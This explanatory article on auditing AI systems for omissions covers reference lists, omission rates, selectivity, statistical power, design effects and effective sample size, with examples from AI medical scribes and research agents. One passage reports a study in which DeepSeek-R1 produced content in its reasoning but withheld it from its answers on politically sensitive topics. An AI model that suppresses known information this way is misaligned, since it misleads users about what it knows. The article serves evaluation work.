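# What to count and how many answers to sample when auditing AI systems for omissions

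## What counts as an omission, and what can an audit of many answers show?

Omission audits measure what an AI system leaves out of its answers. An auditor gives the system a set of queries and compares each answer with a list of what it should contain. The system is usually a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from very large collections of text to write new text. Researchers have run such audits on summaries of medical consultations, on research reports with citations and on descriptions of politicians.

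An *omission* is an item that should be in an answer, by a stated standard, but is missing. False statements are a different fault and need a different check. In *Dont ignore omissions!*, Reiter describes a patient who tells a doctor that he feels hot all the time. A summary of the consultation that leaves this out could lead to a wrong diagnosis even if every sentence in it is true. Reiter also cites a study of LLM recommendations for 100 real medical cases. In 23% of the cases the models gave responses that could cause serious harm, and 76% of these were omissions. Researchers have mostly focused on other faults. Reiter searched the papers of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, and found 96 that mentioned "hallucination" (the usual word for a false statement that a model makes up) and none that mentioned "omission".

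A checker can take a false statement from an answer and look for evidence against it, but an omission "leaves no text to point at" (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*). *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a study of how experts judge answers about scholarly papers, contains a typical case. Asked about modelling a large number of items of one data type, the system discussed computational efficiency and complexity. It missed the central point of the paper it was asked about, that the number of combinations grows exponentially and that this drives all the other computational concerns. A reader who had not seen that paper would have had no reason to suspect a gap.

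An omission can therefore be defined only relative to a *reference list* of the items that an answer to a given query should contain. Each entry is an *eligible item*, a fact, claim or document that the answer could omit. The auditor fixes the list before checking the answer because every answer leaves out countless true things, and an auditor who reads the answer first and then looks for what is missing will always find something.

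The auditor also needs a rule for items that are only partly included. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023), a method for scoring medical summaries, counts a fact as omitted if any part of it is missing, such as the "severe" in "severe pain". Fox and colleagues found that 574 of the 1,791 facts in their clinical notes (32%) appeared in more than one place, so a fact missing from its usual section may still appear under another heading.

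### Where the reference list comes from

When an answer summarises a text, the list of facts to check can come from that text. In MED-OMIT, an LLM splits the transcript of a consultation into single facts, and a further step checks each fact against the summary. But a good summary should leave some facts out, so somebody has to judge which ones matter. Schumacher and colleagues give an example of a summary for a patient with fatigue. Among the facts it omits are her low haemoglobin and her trip to Vermont to explore the mountains. Their scoring gives the missing haemoglobin the full penalty of 1 and the missing trip 0.1, though the trip might be critical if the doctor suspected Lyme disease.

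Such judgements are unstable without written rules. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the same details for importance, the models agreed barely more than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Two models working from a written rubric reached 0.66, though these were a different pair grading a different set of facts. A professional's summary is also an unsafe substitute for the source text. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger collection, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. An auditor who used those notes as reference lists would have left the same facts out of the standard.

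When a system searches for evidence, the auditor can fix a pool of candidate documents in advance and record which ones the system opens. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for AI research agents in *Search Shapes Conclusions*. This method cannot count a decisive study as an omission if the study is missing from the pool. Xiao and colleagues state that their target describes only the chosen documents, not the open web or the true answer to the question.

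Where no source text or pool exists, an audit can use what a panel of other models mentions as the standard. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) put an item on the list when at least 80% of the models that gave a valid description of a political figure mentioned it. They warn that their mostly Western panel may overstate the omission rates of non-Western models. This method also can't detect the omission of an item that the whole panel leaves out.

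Some models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and auditors can look for content that appears in the reasoning but not in the answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, audited the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 this way. Unlike comparisons with the other lists, this one shows that the model had produced the item before leaving it out. But there may be no reasoning to compare. For 12 of their 646 politically sensitive topics, Qiu and colleagues got back neither reasoning nor an answer, and *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) describes a recurring pattern in another version, DeepSeek-R1-70B, in which the reasoning stops immediately after it begins. The reference list is then empty, possibly on the queries where the model withholds most.

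An LLM asked to write the reference list from its own knowledge may leave items out. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, tested models on tasks where the complete correct set was known. Models were much better at judging whether a given candidate belonged to the set than at writing out the set in one pass, and their main error was leaving members out. Review did little to fix this. Models reviewing the lists detected wrongly included members six to seven times as often as missing ones. These results are for writing without extended reasoning. Reasoning closed the gap where a simple rule defined the set, but most reference lists in an omission audit have no such rule. An incomplete list makes the audited system look more complete than it is, because an item missing from both the list and the answer isn't counted.

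### Three claims an audit can make

The weakest claim an audit can support is that omissions occur. One verified case proves it, if the reference list is sound. A buyer or regulator learns little from this claim, since almost any system will eventually omit something.

A stronger claim is that omissions exceed a tolerated rate. The *omission rate* is the number of omissions divided by the number of opportunities for omission, and the auditor has to specify whether it is measured per item or per answer. Leaving one item out of a list of ten is a rate of 10% per item, but the share of answers with at least one omission is usually much higher than the per-item rate. To support the claim, the auditor has to set the tolerated rate beforehand and collect enough answers to distinguish a real excess from chance.

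The remaining claim is that omission is *selective*, meaning that it falls more often on one kind of item, such as adverse evidence, than on comparable items of another kind. Testing this claim requires comparing the omission rates for the two kinds, because the overall rate cannot show whether they differ. A system that drops 30% of both adverse and favourable items omits a lot but is not selective. One that drops 6% of adverse items and 2% of favourable ones is selective, even though it may pass a 10% tolerance. Selectivity is a pattern in the counts and does not imply a motive. Noels and colleagues, who do use the word "censorship", add that outsiders often cannot assess whether an omission was intentional.

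A single answer rarely shows whether a system omits items selectively. Suppose a reference list has four adverse and six favourable items, and an answer omits two of the adverse items and one of the favourable. It has left out half of the adverse evidence and a sixth of the favourable, but a system that dropped three items at random would omit at least two adverse ones a third of the time, because 40 of the 120 ways to choose three items from ten include two or more adverse items.

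A more extreme answer, with all four adverse items missing and all six favourable ones present, would occur only once in 210 times if the system dropped four items at random. Even so, all four adverse items might come from one report that the system failed to find, and a second answer to the same query might include them. Answers on other topics, where the adverse items come from other reports, help to show whether the system missed one report or omits adverse items more generally.

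### The statistical terms

Auditors measure a sample of answers and draw conclusions about all the answers the system would give to queries of that kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the queries as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. The true rate is the average over that population, so auditors can only estimate it. The examples below assume that an auditor takes 100 unrelated queries, collects one answer to each, and checks every answer for a single required item.

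*Sampling error* is the difference between the sample's rate and the true rate that is due to chance. If the true omission rate is 20%, one batch of 100 answers might contain 17 omissions and the next 24, with no change in the system. This error is large enough to mislead people in ordinary model comparisons. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, the same model's scores on two evaluations can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

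The *standard error* measures how far a sample's rate typically falls from the true rate by chance. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate p and n independent observations, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With a rate of 20% and 100 answers, this is 4 percentage points. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, halving it to 2 points takes four times as many answers, or 400.

A *95% confidence interval* runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. An auditor who finds 20 omissions in 100 answers would report an interval from about 12% to about 28%. This simple formula doesn't work for very rare events. If the auditor finds no omissions in 100 answers, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that omissions certainly never happen. If many auditors repeated the exercise and all the assumptions held, about 95% of their intervals would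 contain the true rate. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists it as a common error to believe that one particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate.

The *significance level* is the risk of a false alarm that the auditor accepts for a test, and the auditor must set it before seeing the data. Suppose the tolerated omission rate is 10% and the significance level is 5%. A system exactly at the tolerated rate would show 15 or more omissions in 100 answers about 7% of the time, which is above the 5% level, and 16 or more about 4% of the time. The auditor therefore declares an excess only after finding 16 or more omissions.

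*Power* is the probability that an audit detects an effect of a stated size if it exists. With the cut-off at 16, a system whose true rate is 20% fails about 87% of the time, but one whose true rate is 15%, one and a half times the tolerance, fails only about 43% of the time. Passing this audit is therefore poor evidence that a system's true rate is within 10%. Low power also makes audits appear to contradict each other, and this can happen even when power is good. Greenland and colleagues calculate that when an effect is real and two studies each have 80% power, one will find it and the other will miss it about 32% of the time.

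The *minimum detectable rate* is the smallest true omission rate, or difference in rates, that an audit would detect with a stated power. At 80% power, the audit of 100 answers has a minimum detectable rate of about 19%, nearly double its tolerance. For a two-sided test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, the smallest detectable difference between two rates is about 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power). In Miller's example, two models answer the same questions and the analyst wants to detect a gap of 3 percentage points between their average scores. Under his assumptions about how much the scores vary, that takes about 969 independent questions.

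*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found that researchers, teachers and students misread these quantities even after long training. Greenland and colleagues stress that a surprising test result counts against the whole set of assumptions behind the calculation, not only the hypothesis under test. Another of these assumptions is that nobody picked the analysis because it came out well. The formulas above also assume independent observations. When observations are not independent, one remedy is to include the structure of the data in the analysis. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) do this with models that divide the variation in results among its sources and estimate how hard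 each test item is.

### An invented audit

In this invented example, an auditor wants to know whether an AI system leaves out adverse evidence. The auditor chooses 40 topics, such as 40 medicines, and writes 5 queries on each, for example about use in pregnancy or long-term safety. The system answers each query 5 times, because an LLM usually picks its words partly at random and its answers can vary. The auditor checks all 5 answers against that query's own reference list of 10 items, 4 adverse and 6 favourable.

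| What the auditor has | Number | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 40 | chosen by the auditor |
| Queries | 200 | 40 topics × 5 queries |
| Answers | 1,000 | 200 queries × 5 answers |
| Distinct eligible items | 2,000 (800 adverse, 1,200 favourable) | 200 queries × 10 items |
| Item checks | 10,000 (4,000 adverse, 6,000 favourable) | 1,000 answers × 10 items |

An item check is one decision about whether one item is present in one answer. The audit has 40 topics, 200 queries, 1,000 answers and 10,000 item checks, and the standard-error formula would give very different precision depending on which of these is used as the number of observations. The item checks are not independent, because 10 share each answer, 50 share each query and 250 share each topic.

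## Should an audit count queries, answers, claims or documents?

Suppose the auditor in the invented audit finds an item missing in 300 of the 10,000 item checks, an omission rate of 3% per check. Depending on how they are distributed, those 300 omissions could affect between 3% and 30% of the answers, and between 3% and 100% of the queries. If the auditor publishes only one of these rates, readers have to guess the others.

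### What the auditor samples, checks and analyses

"Unit" can mean several things in an audit. The *unit sampled* is what the auditor draws. The *unit checked* is what the checker judges, one at a time. The *unit of analysis* is what the auditor treats as one observation when calculating a rate and its uncertainty. The *population* is everything the conclusion should cover.

In the invented audit, the auditor samples medicines, writes queries about each one and checks individual items. The unit of analysis could be the item, the answer or the query. The population is presumably all the answers the system would give to people asking about medicines of this kind. If the auditor collected more answers to the same 200 queries, they would learn more about the system's answers on these 40 medicines but nothing about its answers on others.

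An audit can use a different unit at each step. For example, an auditor can check items, report the share of answers with a gap, and calculate the uncertainty from the variation between topics.

### The four candidate units

Counting *queries* shows how many of the things people ask about are covered incompletely. The denominator in the invented audit is 200. This unit is close to what the auditor sampled, and the denominator does not grow when the auditor collects more answers to the same query. However, the five answers to a query may disagree, so the auditor needs a rule for combining them. If the system omitted each item independently 3% of the time, about 78% of queries would have an omission in at least one of their five answers, but only about 0.1% would have an omission in all five. A typical error is to use the "at least one" rule to compare audits that collected different numbers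 of answers per query, even though each additional answer raises the rate.

Whole products are an even coarser unit. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) compared six AI scribes, programs that draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation. They marked each product in which they saw deleted words or omissions at least once. All six were marked, so a buyer can't tell from this result which one omits least.

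Counting *answers* shows how often a reader gets an incomplete answer. The denominator is 1,000. This is usually the easiest rate to explain to a buyer, because people read answers, not averages of items. However, an answer with one minor gap counts the same as one that omits all ten items. A common error is to compare answer rates for queries with different list lengths. If 3% of items are omitted, independently of one another, 14% of answers with a 5-item list would have a gap, compared with 60% of answers with a 30-item list.

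Counting *claims* shows what share of the required facts goes missing. The denominator is 10,000, the number of claims on the reference lists counted once for every answer checked. It also shows which facts the system drops, so an auditor can compare adverse with favourable ones. But the result depends on how finely the auditor splits the claims. "Severe pain in the left knee since Monday" could be one claim or four, and as four it would have four times the weight of a drug allergy counted as one.

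A common mistake is to take claims from the answer instead of the reference list. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that every key claim in an AI-written research report should link to the specific evidence behind it, so that readers can verify it without long searches. This is a good way to catch unsupported statements, but it only covers claims the answer makes.

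Counting *documents* shows which sources the answers leave out. The denominator is the number of eligible documents, again counted once per answer. An auditor can usually match documents by title or identifier, which takes less judgement than deciding whether a paraphrase expresses a particular claim. A missing document can also explain several missing claims at once, as when all four adverse items on a list come from one report. A typical error is to treat a citation as proof of coverage, since an answer can cite a trial for the benefits it found and omit the side effects it reported.

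### Why an answer's own citations cannot reveal omissions

Suppose an answer cites six documents from a reference list of ten, and all six exist and support the sentences that cite them. An auditor would find six sound citations out of six by checking the answer's bibliography, but four missing documents out of ten by checking the reference list. Checking the bibliography more carefully would not reveal the missing four, because they aren't in it. A system could even improve its citation score by citing less, since it would have fewer chances to make a mistake.

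Activity logs solve part of this problem. Rasheed and colleagues note that research agents' logs record the queries and the papers retrieved. An auditor could use these logs to find documents that the system retrieved but left out of its answer. The logs would not show documents that the search never returned.

### Converting between item and answer rates

If a system omits each item independently with probability p, an answer with k eligible items is complete with probability (1 − p)^k. The share of such answers with at least one omission is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 26.3% when p is 3% and k is ten.

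Items may also be omitted together, for example because the system misunderstands the query or returns an error message. If all ten items are always omitted together, the 300 omissions fall in 30 answers, and 3% of answers have a gap. If each omission falls in a different answer, 30% of answers have one. For lists of equal length, the share of answers with a gap always lies between the item omission rate p and k times p, where k is the number of items per list.

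The same uncertainty applies when converting an answer rate into an item rate. A buyer who tolerates gaps in 10% of answers could accept an item omission rate of about 1% if omissions were independent, but 10% if all ten items in an answer were always omitted together.

The table gives five ways in which the 300 omissions could fall. The rate per item check is 3% in every row.

| How the 300 omissions fall | Answers with an omission | Queries with an omission in any answer | Distinct items missing at least once |
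|---|---|---|---|
| Independently (expected values) | 26.3% | 78.2% | 14.1% |
| 300 items missing once each, in 300 answers spread over all queries | 30% | 100% | 15% |
| 60 items missing from all five answers, one item per query | 30% | 30% | 3% |
| 30 answers omit everything, each to a different query | 3% | 15% | 15% |
| 6 queries get five answers that omit everything | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Two very different systems can have the same item rate and the same answer rate. If the items are documents, a system that misses 300 documents once each and a system that misses 60 documents in all five answers can both have an item rate of 3% and an answer rate of 30%. A user of the first system can find a missing document by asking again. Asking the second system again is unlikely to help, and the auditor has reason to suspect that its search cannot find those 60 documents at all. To tell the two systems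 apart, the auditor has to record which item is missing from which answer.

Real systems can get some elements wrong every time and others only sometimes. Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, had ChatGPT-4 write three notes from each of 14 simulated consultations and checked them against experts' lists of key elements. On average, 53% of the elements were correct in all three notes and nearly 30% in only one or two, which leaves roughly 17% that were never correct. So most of the elements that the model missed or garbled at least once were correct in another note.

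Differences between products are larger still. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played recordings of 14 simulated consultations to five AI scribes. All five missed or garbled the same element in only 4.3% of cases, while 59.9% of elements were right with some products and wrong with others. An auditor who pooled the five products could conclude little about any one of them.

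Errors also tend to cluster in particular notes. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, tested two commercial scribes and counted 127 errors of all kinds in 44 notes. If those errors had been spread randomly, about 94% of notes would have had at least one. The actual figure was 70%, because some notes had many errors and others had none. An auditor who estimated the share of faulty notes from the average number of errors per note, assuming errors were independent, would have overstated it.

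### When reference lists differ in length

Every list in the invented audit has ten items, but real lists vary in length. Suppose that 160 of the 200 queries have lists of 5 items and the other 40 have lists of 30. The audit still has 2,000 distinct items and 10,000 checks, but 60% of the checks now come from the 40 queries with long lists. A *pooled* item rate, which divides all omissions by all checks, therefore mostly reflects a fifth of the queries.

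Suppose 270 of the 300 omissions fall on the long lists. The omission rate is then 4.5% on the long lists and 0.75% on the short ones. The pooled rate is 3%, but the average of the 200 queries' rates is 1.5%. If 270 of the omissions fall on the short lists instead, the pooled rate is still 3%, but the average over queries rises to 5.5%.

There is some evidence that longer lists have higher omission rates. Kernberg and colleagues found that the share of elements that were correct in all three notes fell as the number of elements grew, but they had only 14 cases and the result was borderline significant (P = 0.05). If the pattern holds more widely, pooled rates will tend to be higher than the omission rate for a typical query.

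*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI research agents on 144 queries with 44,102 reference items, or about 306 per query. The items for each query form ten branches, each representing a direction that a report could explore. The breadth measure gives each branch equal weight, so that a branch with many items does not dominate, and then gives each query equal weight in the final average. The overall score had a rank correlation of 0.83 with expert ratings of 72 reports, compared with 0.60 for a flat count of items. Equal weighting can't explain all of this difference, because the overall score also rewards reports that follow connected chains of facts.

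Pooling is the right choice when every missing item matters equally, as when a hospital wants to know how many facts will disappear from its records in a year. Weighting queries equally suits a claim about the typical query. If the auditor knows how often people ask each query, weighting by that frequency is better still, because a gap in the answers to a popular query affects more readers. Weighting answers equally gives the same result as weighting queries equally only if every query has the same number of answers. Otherwise, a query with ten answers counts twice as much as a query with five.

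### A census of three AI scribes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran three commercial AI scribes on the same 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were recordings of UK primary-care consultations with actors as patients, 45 were simulated US consultations, and 40 were scenarios the team wrote. One product wrote two notes per consultation and the others wrote one. Two of the products did not cover the same one consultation, so the total was 565 notes.

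An LLM searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular type of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough for review. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each candidate, and a third model settled their disagreements. The reviewers upheld 618 findings.

Fox and colleagues sampled consultations and checked candidate errors, but their main result is a rate per note. At least one verified error appeared in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3%. They resampled whole consultations to calculate the confidence interval of 27.0% to 35.6%. Notes on the same consultation share a transcript and resemble each other, a problem auditors measure with the design effect.

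Fox and colleagues do not claim that the overall share of notes with an error, 31.3%, applies to consultations in general. The share ranged from 13.5% in one set of written scenarios to 43.4% in the UK recordings, so a different mix of consultations would have changed the total. The product that wrote two notes per consultation also had the lowest rate, 21.3% compared with 40.4% and 42.3% for the other two. Weighting the three products equally would raise the overall figure to 34.7%.

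The 618 findings include duplicates, because several of the twelve searches could report the same error. A model grouped the findings that a single correction would resolve, which left about 265 distinct errors. A cruder method, which grouped findings with similar descriptions, gave between 352 and 529.

The amount of duplication varied with the type of error. The 42 findings about physical examinations that the scribes had invented for remote consultations represented about 13 distinct errors, while the 53 findings about diagnoses missing from the notes represented about 32. Percentages of findings therefore give extra weight to errors that several searches caught. The rate per note avoids this problem because a note with an error counts once, however many searches caught the error.

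Duplicates can also make errors look more concentrated than they are. If 618 separate errors had fallen at random on 565 notes, about 66% of the notes would have had at least one. Only 31.3% did, which would suggest that errors are heavily concentrated in certain notes. But 265 of the errors were distinct, and that many would be expected to affect about 37% of the notes, so most of the apparent concentration disappears.

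Omissions make up 143 of the 618 findings, or 23.1%, but they appear in only 15.4% of notes. The 23.1% describes the mix of errors that the reviewers upheld. A clinician who wants to know how often a note will lack something needs the 15.4%. The count of 143 also depends on how Fox and colleagues sorted the findings. The search for omissions produced 78, and a keyword rule assigned the other 65 from the open-ended search.

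### Why the published figures cannot be ranked

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors compare 450 LLM-written notes with the consultation transcripts. The doctors found that the notes omitted 1,712 (3.45%) of the 49,590 transcript sentences, and that 191 (1.47%) of the 12,999 note sentences contained a hallucination.

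By count, omissions were nine times as common as hallucinations, with 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations per note. These percentages make them look only a little more than twice as common because the omission rate is divided by the sentences in the transcript, which averaged 110, and the hallucination rate by the sentences in the note, which averaged 29. Each denominator suits its own error, since a note omits material from the transcript and adds material of its own, but the two rates are not directly comparable.

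The 3.45% also understates how often clinically relevant sentences were omitted. The doctors marked a missing sentence as an omission only if it was clinically relevant, but the denominator is every sentence in the transcript, including small talk.

The 450 notes also come from 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each on 25 transcripts, so they don't describe a single system. One experiment produced 84 omissions in its 25 notes and another produced 235. Asgari and colleagues rejected the second setup as too error-prone, but its omissions still count towards the 3.45%. The transcripts were drawn from 57 consultations, so the 450 notes cover at most 57 different consultations.

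Other researchers report omissions as a share of all errors. In the audits that Fox and colleagues compare with their own, this share ranges from 54% to 86%. Two other studies use different denominators. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked 31 physicians to review AI-drafted notes of their own clinic visits and say whether the notes left out anything they would have included. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, compared the output of a scribe that also processes video with a human scribe's record of simulated medication histories. Some figures in the table were calculated by dividing the published counts.

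| Audit | Standard for what a note should contain | Omissions as a share of errors | Omissions on another unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, product A | judgement of the resident who had read out the script | 83% | 2.5 per note |
| Biro and colleagues, product B | the same | 54% | 1.5 per note |
| Kernberg and colleagues | experts' list for each case | 86.3% | about 20 per case |
| Anderson and colleagues | experts' list for each case | 76.3% | 13% to 34% of listed elements, depending on the product |
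| Asgari and colleagues | clinically relevant sentences in the transcript | 90% | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Fox and colleagues | transcript, as judged by a panel of models | 23.1% | 15.4% of notes |
| Taylor and colleagues | what the physician would have written | not available | 18% of notes |
| Menz and colleagues | human scribe's record | 22% | 0.5% of data points |

The share of errors that are omissions depends on how many other errors a product makes, so it doesn't measure the omission rate. In Anderson and colleagues' results, one product omitted 13.3% of the listed elements and another omitted 34.1%. Omissions made up about 80% of the first product's errors but only 74% of the second's, because the second also made many more errors of other kinds. A buyer who chose the product with the lower share would have chosen the one that omitted more than twice as much.

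The omission shares of Biro and colleagues' two products differ for a similar reason. Product A made 55 omissions and 11 other errors, while product B made 33 omissions and 28 other errors. If product B had made only 11 other errors, its omission share would have been 75% instead of 54%, with the same 33 omissions. The share also depends on how severe an error must be for the auditor to count it. In Asgari and colleagues' study, omissions made up 90% of all errors but 77% of those that reviewers thought could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

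The standards differ just as much. Kernberg and colleagues counted every missing element on a detailed list, while Taylor and colleagues relied on what a busy physician noticed, usually within a day of the visit. Reviewers using a long list will find omissions in notes that a physician would call complete. How strictly reviewers judge each candidate also matters, and it changed the census results a great deal.

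Only Fox and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues use the same unit, the share of notes with at least one omission. Their figures of 15.4% and 18% are close, but this is weak evidence that either is right. Taylor and colleagues studied one product in real visits, with physicians who volunteered for the trial, while Fox and colleagues studied three products in staged consultations. Fox and colleagues describe the match as consistency, not validation.

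### Choosing the unit from the claim

Before collecting any answers, the auditor should write down the claim the audit will make, in the form "the system omits something in X% of Y", where Y is the denominator. An auditor who chooses the unit after seeing the results can pick whichever rate looks best or worst. The 300 omissions in the invented audit, for example, can be reported as several different rates.

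To test whether people often get incomplete answers, the auditor should count answers and weight the queries by how often people ask them. To test whether the system drops a certain share of required facts, or drops adverse facts more often than favourable ones, the auditor should count the claims on the reference list and decide in advance whether long lists deserve more weight. To test whether certain studies never reach the reader, the auditor should count documents, treating a document as missing only if it is absent from every answer to the query. To test whether the system handles some subjects badly, the auditor should count queries or whole topics, with a fixed number of answers for each and a fixed rule for combining them.

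The auditor should calculate the margin of error from the variation between the units sampled from the population, whatever the denominator of the rate. In the invented audit, a conclusion about medicines in general therefore rests on 40 topics, even if the rate's denominator is 10,000 item checks.

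## How much does a further answer to the same query add?

Another answer to an existing query usually costs much less than a new query and its reference list. But each further answer adds less information than the one before, because answers to the same query resemble each other. The system receives the same words each time and often retrieves the same documents. If its search can't find a particular trial, that trial will be missing from every answer.

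Suppose a system omits a required item from 20% of its answers. If answers were independent, a second answer to the same query would have a 20% chance of an omission whether or not the first had one. In practice, some queries are harder than others, so the second answer might have a 40% chance of an omission if the first had one and a 15% chance if it didn't. The auditor can then partly predict the second answer from the first, so the pair gives less information than answers to two unrelated queries.

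Treating such answers as independent is called *pseudoreplication*. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of cultural values in language models, traces the term to Hurlbert, who used it for pooling repeated measurements of one experimental unit as if they were separate units. An auditor who asks one query 1,000 times and finds 400 omissions would calculate an interval of about 37% to 43%. That interval is sound for this query, but it does not measure how the rate varies between queries, so it cannot support a claim about the system's answers in general.

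### From correlation to effective sample size

The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ (rho), measures how alike two observations from the same cluster are. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) defines it as the share of total variance that lies between clusters. If the clusters are queries, the variance between them comes from differences in their omission rates, and the variance within them comes from chance differences between answers to the same query. The chances of 40% and 15% in the example correspond to a ρ of 0.25.

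To see what this does to precision, score each answer 1 if it has an omission and 0 if it doesn't, and call the variance of one score σ². The sum of m independent scores has variance mσ². If the scores are correlated, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds a further ρσ². Dividing the total by m² gives the variance of the average score:

(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The first part is the variance for independent answers. The second part, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. Clustering multiplies the standard error by the square root of this factor. Anglin takes the idea from survey statistics, where Kish proposed it in 1965 for surveys that sample people in groups, such as residents of the same neighbourhood.

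The *effective sample size* is the number of observations divided by the design effect. With five answers per query and a ρ of 0.25, the design effect is 1 + 4(0.25) = 2, so the five answers are worth 2.5 independent ones. As the number of answers per query grows, the effective sample size from one query approaches a limit of 1/ρ, which is 4 here.

| Correlation within a query | 2 answers | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers | Limit |
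|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.90 | 4.17 | 6.90 | 10.26 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 1.60 | 2.50 | 3.08 | 3.48 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a study of how many human votes it takes to compare two models, rearranges the formula to show how many observations a chosen effective size requires. With a ρ of 0.25, an auditor needs 3 answers for an effective size of 2, 9 answers for an effective size of 3, and infinitely many for an effective size of 4. The study found almost no clustering in its own data, which came from a website where visitors rarely submit the same prompt twice, and allowing for correlation within prompts left the standard errors practically unchanged.

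An effective sample size calculated for one question about the data may be wrong for another. In an experiment on documents, *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found that the same 1,000 rows were worth about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for the 95th percentile. An auditor who has calculated the correlation for "the answer omits at least one item" should therefore calculate it again for "the answer omits a drug interaction".

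### Queries on the same topic

Answers to different queries can be correlated too. In the invented audit, five queries concern the same medicine, and a system that has little information about that medicine may omit items from its answers to all five. Suppose the correlation is 0.25 between two answers to the same query and 0.05 between two answers to different queries on the same topic. For each answer, there are 4 others to the same query and 20 to the other queries on its topic. The design effect is therefore 1 + 4(0.25) + 20(0.05) = 3, and the 1,000 answers provide about as much information as 333 independent ones.

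If 20% of the answers have an omission, the formula for independent answers gives an interval of 17.5% to 22.5%. Accounting for the design effect widens the interval to between 15.7% and 24.3%.

If the variance of a single answer is set to 1, the average for one topic has a variance of 0.12. Of this, 0.05 comes from differences between topics, 0.04 from differences between queries on the same topic (0.20 divided by 5 queries) and 0.03 from differences between answers to the same query (0.75 divided by 25 answers). Sampling more answers per query reduces only the 0.03 component. The table shows the effect of several changes to the plan.

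| Design | Answers | Worth in independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 40 topics, 5 queries each, 1 answer per query | 200 | 167 |
| 40 topics, 5 queries each, 5 answers per query | 1,000 | 333 |
| 40 topics, 5 queries each, 10 answers per query | 2,000 | 381 |
| 40 topics, 10 queries each, 5 answers per query | 2,000 | 471 |
| 80 topics, 5 queries each, 5 answers per query | 2,000 | 667 |
| 40 topics, 5 queries each, unlimited answers | no limit | 444 |

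Doubling the number of answers per query is equivalent to adding 48 independent answers, while doubling the number of topics is equivalent to adding 333. Even with unlimited queries and answers, 40 topics would equal at most 800 independent answers, because each topic can contribute no more than 1/0.05 = 20.

### Measured correlations

The correlations of 0.25 and 0.05 are assumptions, but researchers have measured similar quantities. *Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) asked four AI models with web search to recommend estate agents, car salespeople and insurance brokers in European cities, and recorded whether each answer named a person. Each model answered each of the 120 prompts five times. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) tested Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It used the same 350 prompts across eight model variants and three sets of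 safety instructions.

Checking the same answer repeatedly, instead of sampling more answers, raises the same problem. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez had seven AI models judge whether answers agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged each answer ten times.

The census of three AI scribes gives two more cases, because Fox and colleagues report intervals with and without an allowance for candidate errors that come from the same consultation. Their reviewers upheld 10.48% of the candidates. The interval was 8.9% to 12.1% when they resampled whole consultations and 9.72% to 11.29% when they treated candidates as independent. The scribe figures in the table are estimates from the widths of the intervals and the average cluster size. The figures from Zhang and Martinez are for the half of their data with equal numbers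 of right and wrong answers.

| Data | Observations per cluster | Correlation | Design effect | Observations | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Żatuchin, answers to one prompt | 20 | 0.258 | 5.90 | 2,400 | 407 |
| *The Granularity Gap*, answers to one prompt | about 25 | 0.171 | 5.15 | 8,830 | 1,716 |
| Fox and colleagues, candidate errors from one consultation | about 42 | about 0.08 | about 4.2 | 5,898 | about 1,400 |
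| Fox and colleagues, notes on one consultation | about 4 | about 0.08 | about 1.2 | 565 | about 450 |
| Zhang and Martinez, one judge's ratings of one answer | 10 | 0.50 to 0.93 | 5.5 to 9.3 | 10 | 1.07 to 1.81 |

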